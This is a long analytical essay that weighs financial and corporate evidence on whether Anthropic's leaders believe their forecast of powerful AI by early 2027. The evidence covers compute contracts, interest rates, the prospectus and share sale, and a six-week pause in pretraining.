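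The ruin constraint isn't a defense against this criticism, because it limits what a company orders, not what it expects. Anthropic could have thought growth of more than tenfold quite possible and still ordered cautiously. But Amodei seems not to have expected such fast growth. He described tenfold as the top of the planned range, and he told Bloomberg that the quarter had brought "faster growth than we ever possibly anticipated".

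In the same interview, though, Amodei said that "in one sense" Anthropic's success had not surprised him. He had concluded from a smooth line on a graph that Anthropic would probably have the highest revenue of any AI company at about that time. The two remarks are compatible if he expected tenfold growth to continue and was surprised only when growth exceeded that. Few companies with $9 billion in revenue would even consider reaching $90 billion in a year, so the plan was cautious only compared with the growth that occurred.

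The criticism still has some force. Anthropic seems to have planned by extending its own sales trend, and its leaders evidently did not expect progress toward powerful AI to push sales above it in early 2026. This is only weak evidence that they were unsure of the early date, because someone can be right about when a technology will arrive and still misjudge what customers will pay for its predecessors.

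## Whether spending on compute shows confidence in the date

Patel thought that leaders who believed Anthropic's forecast would have bought more compute. One could also argue the opposite from the same contracts, that nobody would promise $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing, without expecting powerful AI soon. Both arguments infer what people believe from what they pay for, which economists call revealed preference.

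The argument assumes that Anthropic's contracts would cost it dearly if its expectations were wrong, and that signing them would have been foolish if powerful AI were still many years away. If both premises are true and Anthropic's leaders are competent, they must expect powerful AI soon. The first premise holds, but for a smaller sum than the headline total. The second is much weaker, because a company that expected powerful AI in 2035 would have had several good reasons to sign most of the same contracts.

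### Who pays if Anthropic is wrong

Signing a compute contract is evidence that Anthropic believes its forecast only to the extent that it would lose by being wrong. About a quarter of its total commitments depend on conditions or carry termination rights, and it can leave the SpaceX contract in the spring of 2027. The right to exit reduces what Anthropic would lose if the forecast were wrong, so signing a contract that includes one is weaker evidence of confidence in the date.

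Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it, and in effect fund some of its purchases from them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* refers to "Big AI's circular economy". *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces Amazon's funding of Anthropic through Amazon's filings. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In the spring of 2026, Amazon had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and had agreed to a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon can therefore give Anthropic money, receive some of it back as payment for computing, and keep the shares.

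Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion for 1% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and the company spends the money on the supplier's machines, in effect paying for them with shares. If the machines sit idle, the company doesn't have to return the money. If powerful AI arrives and the company's value rises to $10 trillion, the shares it gave up for $10 billion of compute will be worth $100 billion. Founders who were sure of an early date would therefore rather borrow than sell shares, so buying compute with shares is weaker evidence of confidence than buying it with debt.

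However, money from suppliers covers only a small part of Anthropic's bills. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least about $11 billion a year under a ten-year contract, and the $8.0 billion and the $5.0 billion together would cover 14 months of that. Amazon has less reason to worry about the arrangement than Anthropic does, because in the first quarter of 2026 it recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly on its Anthropic shares, which is more than Anthropic has to pay it in a year.

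Broadcom carries a different part of the risk. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, so it would bear most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders could agree to the loan because they trusted Broadcom, whatever they thought of Anthropic's forecast.

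OpenAI depends even more on a supplier that is also a shareholder. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors report that about half went to Microsoft. That is roughly $17 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion.

Anthropic still has a lot to lose, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft an average of about $34 billion a year even if its customers leave. That is slightly more than it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Its leaders must have been confident about something when they signed, but not necessarily about the date of powerful AI.

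### Reasons to sign with a late date in mind

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's compute spending is that customers were already waiting. In the first half of 2026, its compute commitments grew nearly sixfold, roughly in step with its sales. Its forecast barely changed in that time, and if anything Amodei's dates became slightly later, so the forecast alone can't explain the increase in commitments.

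One weakness of that comparison is that Anthropic could not have financed so many contracts in 2025. Its leaders may have wanted the machines all along and ordered them once sales made it possible. Belief in the forecast could then still be part of the reason for the contracts, even if sales explain their timing.

Fear of competitors is another reason to spend on compute. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an economic model from 1980 in which companies race for a prize that only one can win. Each invests as if it might be the winner, so together they invest more than they would if they cooperated. Companies that share a market can also overbuild. If three companies each build for half of a $1 trillion market, they end up with enough capacity for $1.5 trillion. None of them needs a view about when powerful AI will arrive, because losing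 a customer to a rival in 2027 hurts them whether it arrives that year or in 2035.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can leave quickly, so the fear of losing them is reasonable. But Axios wrote in June 2026 that AI was unlikely to be a winner-take-all market. If a company can lose some customers and still do well, it has less reason to build computing capacity at any price.

Compute is also useful on any timeline. The same chips can serve today's customers, train next year's model or run powerful AI, and some of Anthropic's leases last long enough for all three. Cape Fear Advisors found one such lease in the filings of TeraWulf, a data center company. It gives Anthropic about 0.4 gigawatts at a site in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. A company that expected powerful AI in 2035 would have the site for seven years before that date and about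 twelve years after it, so the lease suits a 2035 forecast at least as well as Anthropic's earlier one.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far such contracts should move someone's opinion. Suppose that a firm expecting powerful AI by 2027 would sign contracts like Anthropic's 90% of the time, and a firm expecting it in 2035 would sign them 60% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds about which kind of firm Anthropic is should then conclude:

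probability of the 2027 view = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The contracts change the observer's estimate by only ten percentage points. The 60% chance that a firm expecting a later date would sign them is a guess, but they require revenue of only two to three times Anthropic's October run rate, which a successful software business could reach without powerful AI. The table shows the results for other guesses and for an observer who starts at 20%.

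| Chance that a firm expecting 2035 would sign | Result from even odds | Result from a 20% starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% |

The compute contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic is confident in its date only if hardly any firm that expected powerful AI later would have signed them. Their dollar value matters only if it makes such a firm less likely to sign.

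Counting each contract as new evidence would also be a mistake, because the same leaders signed all of Anthropic's contracts within about a year and probably for the same reasons. If waiting customers explain the first contract, they probably explain most of the others too. Ten contracts, each 1.5 times as likely from a firm that expects powerful AI early, would raise the probability that Anthropic expects it early from 50% to 98% only if they were independent.

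### OpenAI and the cloud companies

A company that orders more compute is not necessarily more confident that powerful AI will arrive early. OpenAI announced more than 30 gigawatts of partnerships in 2025, about three times what Anthropic was reportedly planning a few months later. At Amodei's price, 30 gigawatts would cost $300–450 billion a year, or 23 to 34 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The Decoder notes that much about those partnerships remains unclear, and Amodei doubted whether some of his competitors had done the calculations. If he is right, the size of an order depends at least as much on a company's attitude to risk as on its date for powerful AI.

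The large cloud companies have spent far more than either. Wachter and Wachter put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. They expect about $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, which would bring the four-year total to roughly $2.45 trillion.

Microsoft and Alphabet, like Anthropic, have sharply increased their spending, although their executives have given later dates than Anthropic, or none. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in February 2025 that announcing artificial general intelligence was a kind of benchmark hacking, and that he would look for 10% growth in the world economy instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said that spring that artificial general intelligence was five to ten years away. Microsoft's spending was on course to rise from $65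 billion in its 2025 fiscal year to about $175 billion in 2026, and Alphabet's from $91 billion to $180 billion.

Elon Musk predicted an early date but still rented computing capacity to a competitor. In May 2026 he said that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. That same month, his company SpaceX rented a large data center to Anthropic. SpaceX can take the machines back on 90 days' notice, so Musk gave up less than it seems.

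The cloud companies' spending also depends partly on Anthropic's. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on orders for Amazon's chips, 2 gigawatts from OpenAI and 5 gigawatts from Anthropic. Treating Anthropic's contract and Amazon's building program as separate signs of confidence therefore partly counts the same order twice.

Wachter and Wachter make the most careful attempt to calculate what these companies' managers believe. They start from the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. Assuming that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, this spending was just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. In their model, a company that maximizes profit expands its equipment in proportion to productivity, so the size of the expansion reveals how large a rise in productivity its managers believe in:

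productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Four years of investment total $2,452 billion, and the other figures allow for equipment wearing out. To expect this spending to break even, managers would have to believe that AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. Rivalry alone doesn't account for this multiple, which would still range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle if each company assumed it would be the only survivor.

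In this calculation, the rise in productivity happened before 2024, and the spending up to 2027 requires no further breakthrough. So managers might spend $2.45 trillion if they valued only the technology they already had and gave no thought to powerful AI. Wachter and Wachter equate the country of geniuses in Amodei's forecast with 300 million workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that would take about three more productivity jumps the size of the one before 2024. The companies' spending is therefore strong evidence that their managers think AI is very valuable, but the value it implies falls far short of what Amodei describes, and the spending has almost no bearing on his date.

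### A contract that would separate the dates

A contract would be better evidence of confidence in the date if a firm expecting powerful AI in 2027 might sign it and a firm expecting it in 2035 would almost certainly refuse. An example is a contract for 30 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 only, with no right to cancel. The buyer could not count on many years of ordinary sales to recover the money. Thirty gigawatts is a quarter of the compute that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in those two years. At Amodei's price it would cost $600–900 billion, while Anthropic's contracts come to $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

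Even a firm that expects powerful AI early would usually refuse such a contract, because a delay would bankrupt it. Suppose it would sign 30% of the time, and a firm that expects powerful AI late would sign 2% of the time. A signature would then raise the probability that a firm expects an early date from 50% to 94%, while the lack of one would lower it only to 42%. Anthropic has not signed anything like this, but that is only weak evidence that its leaders doubt the forecast.

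Smaller contracts could also show confidence in the date if Anthropic paid much more to get compute sooner. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid an estimated 40–55% more for compute at short notice, but it needed the machines for customers who were already waiting. Paying the same premium for machines to run an unfinished model would be much better evidence, particularly if it borrowed the money. Companies, households and governments that expect to be far richer in 2030 gain by borrowing in 2026 and repaying later, which is why some economists look for evidence of beliefs about AI in the bond market.

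### The interest-rate argument

The best-known attempt to infer dates for advanced AI from financial behavior is Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected such AI soon, whether it raised world economic growth to more than 30% a year or caused human extinction.

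People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. A standard formula in economics expresses this:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. In the essay that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With those values, the real rate is 3% if growth is 2% and 31% if growth is 30%.

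Stock prices are harder to interpret. They might rise if investors expected AI to bring fast growth, and would fall if investors expected extinction. But fast growth could also lower stock prices by raising interest rates, which reduces the present value of future profits.

Chow and colleagues found that high real interest rates tended to precede high growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The evidence on the risk of death is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

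The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. They thought market prices were decisive evidence against advanced AI arriving within ten years.

Bonds have two advantages over compute contracts as a test of the forecast. Most bond buyers have no AI models to sell. A 30-year bond also lasts much longer than any delay in adoption that Amodei considers plausible, so slow adoption can't explain why its rate is low.

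The table applies the same formula to Amodei's odds. It assumes that any fast growth starts in 2036 and lasts for the remaining 20 years of a 30-year bond, and that everyone shares in it equally.

| Chance of fast growth from 2036 | Real rate if growth rises to 10% | Real rate if growth rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.6% |

If bond investors agreed with Amodei that powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036, and expected it to raise economic growth to even 10%, they would demand a real interest rate of about 7%.

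### Where real rates stand

Real rates have risen a lot since 2022 but are still far below 7%. The 30-year rate was around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year rate reached 2.92% on November 16 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026) and was still approaching 3% on December 4 (MarketWatch, *Bond yields are flashing the warning that preceded the 2008 crash*, 2026).

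In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed the rise in March, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%. He said the rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what people in San Francisco should expect if they were right about AI. He thought rates could rule out growth of 30% in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect.

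The rise in interest rates may have little to do with expectations of powerful AI. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and Robertson reports that investors were demanding higher returns to buy them. Governments were also borrowing heavily, and traders expected central banks to raise rates. To the extent that AI companies' borrowing pushed rates up, the rise was a result of their spending on data centers and so isn't an independent check on it.

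Economists disagree about how much even that borrowing matters. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) points out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI stocks fell sharply in early November, and blames government deficits. Yields had fallen along with AI stocks in October, but MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes that to investors rushing into safe bonds.

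Direct tests don't find that AI news raises interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines estimates of the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day windows around major AI releases, these estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

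Andrews and Farboodi found something similar in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), which looks at 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would rise. The result may depend on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers a broader set and reports that beliefs may not have shifted overall.

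Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth or become less worried about extinction. AI's profits may go mostly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they gain and buy more bonds, while other bond buyers expect to be poorer. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality, and argued that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone and that wealthy people's wish to spend early would have the most influence on rates. Their argument is weaker for growth of 5% or 10%.

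Uncertainty is a deeper problem for the argument, because it gives bond yields the same weakness as compute contracts. Both depend heavily on the bad scenario and much less on the most likely one. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the real rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors in the model are cautious and don't know whether the next breakthrough will come, so they want bonds in case it doesn't.

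A real rate of 3% is therefore decent evidence that bond investors as a group don't share Amodei's 90% confidence in powerful AI by 2036, at least if they expect it to make most people much richer. They may still give it a substantial chance. The rate also isn't evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, since they have seen models that bond investors haven't.

### Whether the forecast serves to raise money

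Anthropic's leaders could also be predicting powerful AI because the prediction helps them raise money. A company that might soon have powerful AI is worth more to investors than one that only sells coding tools, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its shares began trading. A sincere forecaster and a promoter would both announce an early date, so the announcement alone isn't evidence of sincerity.

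The timing of the forecasts is also weak evidence. Amodei gave Patel his even odds in February 2026, the same month as a large funding round, but Anthropic has raised money so often that almost any statement falls close to one.

A forecast date that keeps receding is more suspicious. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Eleven months later, Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which puts it between early 2027 and early 2029. A promoter benefits from a date that stays near without ever arriving. However, an honest forecaster who found progress slightly slower than expected would have made the same revision, and Amodei called his estimate a hunch.

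Anthropic's compute deal announcements also somewhat support the suspicion. It announced up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, but its minimum payments cover about one. The larger number impresses investors, and Anthropic pays nothing for the extra capacity if it never uses it. Other AI companies do the same, so this is better evidence about the industry's habits than about Anthropic's sincerity.

Anthropic's projections for investors are the best evidence against the suspicion that it invented the forecast to sell shares. If it had, it would have built the forecast into those projections, which buyers of shares read most closely. Instead, it projected a low figure of at most $70 billion for 2028, although that could also mean that its leaders only half believed the date.

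The specific date also suggests that Anthropic believes its forecast, because a promoter would have avoided giving one. Anthropic wrote "late 2026 or early 2027" on the web page that presented its submission to the government, and that date could be proved wrong within about two years. Amodei has since called for AI developers to slow down, which would be an odd request if he were only promoting his company, because its value depends on speed. A skeptic can answer that warning people about an extremely powerful product also advertises it.

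By 2026 Anthropic no longer needed the forecast to attract investors, because its revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. Axios wrote in June that Wall Street already knew the company's story well, and that most large investors would in effect be buying a share of the whole AI industry. Amodei still repeated the full definition in January 2026 and gave new odds in February. If the forecast had been only a sales pitch, that would have been a good time to drop the date, before it could be proved wrong.

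Sincerity and self-interest can also go together. Halperin observes that people in San Francisco are staking their own careers and tens of billions of dollars on an early date. People who expect an early date are more likely to start an AI company, and investors who agree with them are more likely to fund it. A company's leaders can therefore honestly hold the belief that is most useful for raising money. Internal plans would be better evidence than public statements. If Anthropic's private budgets or research schedules assumed a much later date than the one it gave the White House, that would largely confirm the suspicion that it doesn't believe its public forecast.

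## What the prospectus, the share sale and the training delay add

Anthropic keeps its budgets and research schedules private, but it had to describe its business in the prospectus. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially misleading statement or omission in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei runs a much smaller risk when he guesses in an interview at a date for powerful AI.

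### Growth warnings and the missing date

The threat of lawsuits makes companies write cautiously. If Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 and been wrong, buyers who lost money could have argued that the prediction misled them. If it had predicted too little, the shares would probably have risen, leaving buyers with no loss to recover. US law shields many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those in an initial public offering. An honest opinion isn't misleading just because it turns out wrong, so Anthropic could have repeated Amodei's even odds and called them a hunch. Its lawyers had little reason to want that in the prospectus, because a court could later ask what the hunch was based on.

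About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline, but that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for its compute. Both can be true because revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up about 1,200% on a year earlier, while the signed contracts need growth of only about 34–51% a year.

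The expected slowdown in revenue growth doesn't contradict the forecast either. Amodei thought powerful AI might let a large company grow its revenue three- to tenfold each year, and even tenfold growth would be slower than the recent thirteenfold. Fast-growing companies routinely warn investors that their growth will slow, so Anthropic would have included the warning whether its leaders expected powerful AI in 2027 or in 2035.

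No date for powerful AI has turned up in the filing's opening pages or in press coverage of the rest. Reporters noticed its warnings about human extinction and the limits of the insurance industry, so they would probably have noticed a date too. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei saying in Anthropic's video for investors that "we can create an age of miracles", but the quoted passage gives no date. The lack of a date is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because careful lawyers would have left one out in any case.

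Legal caution encourages a company to disclose dangers, since it can get into trouble for leaving one out. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, still thought it played down the danger and made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

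### The November wording on AI research

The most informative statement in the prospectus is about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the November 2 amendment, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

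Anthropic was not reporting that its current models had doubled the pace. It had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the second amendment, and said in the technical report that the model probably had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

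The late end of the range Amodei gave in February 2026 was early 2029, 27 months after the November 10 amendment. If progress ran twice as fast from the amendment on, those 27 months of progress would take 13 or 14 months, moving the late end to about the end of 2027. The date would move less if the doubling came later or if Amodei's estimate already allowed for some acceleration.

Anthropic also had a reason to declare the threshold met early. If it had waited until it could measure a doubling, it might have had to admit that it had passed the threshold months before taking the associated precautions. Caution therefore leads the company to understate its future revenue and to overstate how soon its models will be dangerous. AI could also double the pace of research without outdoing Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Even so, a company that expected slow progress would have been unlikely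 to put this sentence in a document that investors can sue over.

Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models help build better models, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without this. This is close to a forecast, but it has no date, and it would attract investors as well as warn them.

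### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price. It first offered 825 million shares (AiSeek, *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share*, 2026) at $70–78 each. On November 18, it set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their full option to buy another 147 million, which Anthropic announced when the sale closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

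| | Planned | Priced on November 18 | Closed on November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the public offering | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price per share | $70–78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total value | $58–64 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part, before fees | – | $79.4 billion | $91.6 billion |
| Separate private placement | $26 billion | – | $26.0 billion |

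The widely reported $81.3 billion is only part of what Anthropic raised. Including the private placement, it received $117.6 billion before fees, for about 8% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, which brings the total to about $264 billion. If revenue covered every other cost, that would pay the scheduled compute bills until about the middle of 2029. It would also have covered the $233 billion shortfall if Anthropic had ordered $300 billion a year of compute and its revenue had then stayed flat for a year.

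The private placement went to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them supply Anthropic or make parts for the chips it uses, so they profit from its orders as well as from its shares. Their $26.0 billion investment is more than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the year to September 2027. Like Amazon's earlier investments, it is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the same sum from an investor that doesn't profit from Anthropic's orders.

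The market price is also an imprecise measure of what investors expect. CBS News reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and reached $114.99, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, before falling to about $95 that afternoon. The following week they dipped below $83, according to Parekh. What was known about powerful AI did not change enough in those few days to explain these swings.

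### Why shares are safer than debt

Anthropic never has to repay the people who bought its shares, so if revenue comes a year late, they lose money but the company doesn't miss a payment. Under Amodei's 10th percentile rule, $117.6 billion of new cash raises the safe limit on the compute bill by the same amount. Spread over a five-year contract, that is $23.5 billion a year, enough for about 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts at Amodei's price. Anthropic could instead leave its orders unchanged and use the cash to make bankruptcy less likely.

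If Anthropic had borrowed the money on the terms of its Broadcom notes, at 9% a year compounded quarterly, it would owe about $184 billion after five years whether or not powerful AI had arrived. The shares it sold will be worth more than that only if the company is then worth more than about $2.3 trillion, ignoring any later share sales. Owners should prefer selling shares if they expect the company to be worth less than this, and borrowing if they expect it to be worth much more.

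Amodei's prediction of trillions in revenue before 2030 implies a much higher value for Anthropic. Suppose the industry earns $2 trillion a year in revenue, Anthropic earns a third of it, and investors value the company at ten times its revenue, about half the multiple they paid in November. Anthropic would be worth $6.7 trillion, and the 8% it sold would be worth about $520 billion. Its earlier owners would have given up roughly $340 billion more than the loan would have cost them.

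The best argument that the sale shows doubt is that an owner confident in the forecast would rather borrow than sell shares. If Anthropic were worth $6.7 trillion in the good case and $1 trillion otherwise, an owner who didn't mind risk would prefer to borrow if the good case had roughly a one-in-four chance or better. Amodei's stated odds are well above that.

But Anthropic's owners do care about risk, and they may not have been able to borrow instead of selling shares. Few lenders would offer another $117.6 billion at 9% to a company that already relies on guarantees from Google and Broadcom. At the 15% that investors were demanding from CoreWeave in November, with interest also added quarterly, the debt would grow to about $246 billion in five years. Selling shares would then have cost more than borrowing only if Anthropic were worth more than $3 trillion by that time.

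Owners who believed the forecast would also have had a use for the cash. If Patel is right that a gigawatt of AI workers could earn $100 billion a year, $117.6 billion of compute would earn at least $780 billion in one year, more than the shares would be worth in the example. An owner who believed the forecast and could not borrow more should therefore sell shares to buy compute. Anthropic's use of the money will be better evidence of its expectations than the sale itself. Large new orders for 2027 would suggest confidence, while keeping the money in the bank would look more like insurance.

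Anthropic's existing shareholders put only 23.6 million shares into the offering, worth about $2 billion, or 2% of the total. This would make sense if they expect the price to rise a lot, but underwriters normally stop most insiders from selling in the first months, so they may have had little choice. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Even an employee who was sure of the forecast might sensibly have sold, to buy a house or to avoid keeping all their savings in one company.

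### The six-week delay

Ten days after the sale closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, the model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

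He also said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a median estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that the model behind this estimate probably understates the delay slightly. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, and better training methods found in that time can go into the delayed AI model.

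The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the automation of AI research. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

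### What six weeks cost Anthropic

The delay hardly changes Anthropic's compute bill. The company owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, or about $8.1 billion for six weeks, and it must pay most of that whether or not it trains a new model. If pretraining would have used a fifth of the compute, that share costs about $1.6 billion over the six weeks, which Anthropic would waste only if it left those machines idle.

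Anthropic can instead use the machines for safety research or to serve customers. If demand were high enough, serving customers could bring in nearly $5 billion in six weeks, at the $3 of revenue per dollar of compute in Amodei's simplified example. Anthropic often had too little capacity over the previous year, so the delay may raise its revenue in the short run.

The larger cost comes when the next model's release is delayed. At October's growth of 14% a month, a company running six weeks behind has about 17% less revenue than it would have had, or $17 billion a year on a run rate of $100 billion. That is an upper limit, because it assumes all growth depends on the new model. Anthropic also sells its existing models to new customers, and current customers keep finding more uses for them.

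For someone who expects trillions in revenue soon, the cost depends on how long the pause delays powerful AI. Delaying $1 trillion a year in revenue would cost $115 billion if the delay were six weeks, but only $5–8 billion if it were two or three days. Anthropic could lose more if a rival used the time to overtake it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic would have lost little ground to OpenAI.

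Another reader, Archimedes, asked whether the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and been about to spend its compute on the later stages of training anyway. A third reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Investors were not alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

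### Whether the delay shows belief

The training delay is consistent with Amodei's statements about AI progress. People who think the next model could be dangerous have a good reason to secure it before they build it. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had sped up sharply since the summer, and in November he added that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

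The pause is also consistent with a later date for powerful AI. A company that expected it in 2035 would still lose a lot of money if someone stole its best model in 2027. It might also want to influence lawmakers. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles he wants Congress to adopt. The pause costs so little that such a company could accept it almost as easily as one that expected powerful AI within a year.

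A company that doubted the forecast would give up even less by waiting 14 days, because two weeks without its new models would barely slow its research unless they were as useful to researchers as Anthropic says. Longer waits would be better evidence, and so would holding back finished models that customers want to buy, because the company would lose sales it could count. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused some model launches.

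In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The sale added shareholders who want growth, but it also gave Anthropic the cash to survive a slower year. New investors can't force Anthropic to speed up, because a company that the seven founders own has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

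Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally paused pretraining for six weeks. Either the company had presented itself to investors as more ordinary than it was, or the pause was too small a sacrifice to count as slowing down.

The pause does matter for the literal forecast. If pretraining takes three months and the later stages two, a model begun in mid-November would be ready in April 2027, and one begun in January would be ready in June. Anthropic's next generation would then miss the early 2027 date it gave the White House, so powerful AI could arrive on time only through further work on existing models or from another company. Anthropic's choice to wait could explain a miss of a few weeks, but not a miss of a year.
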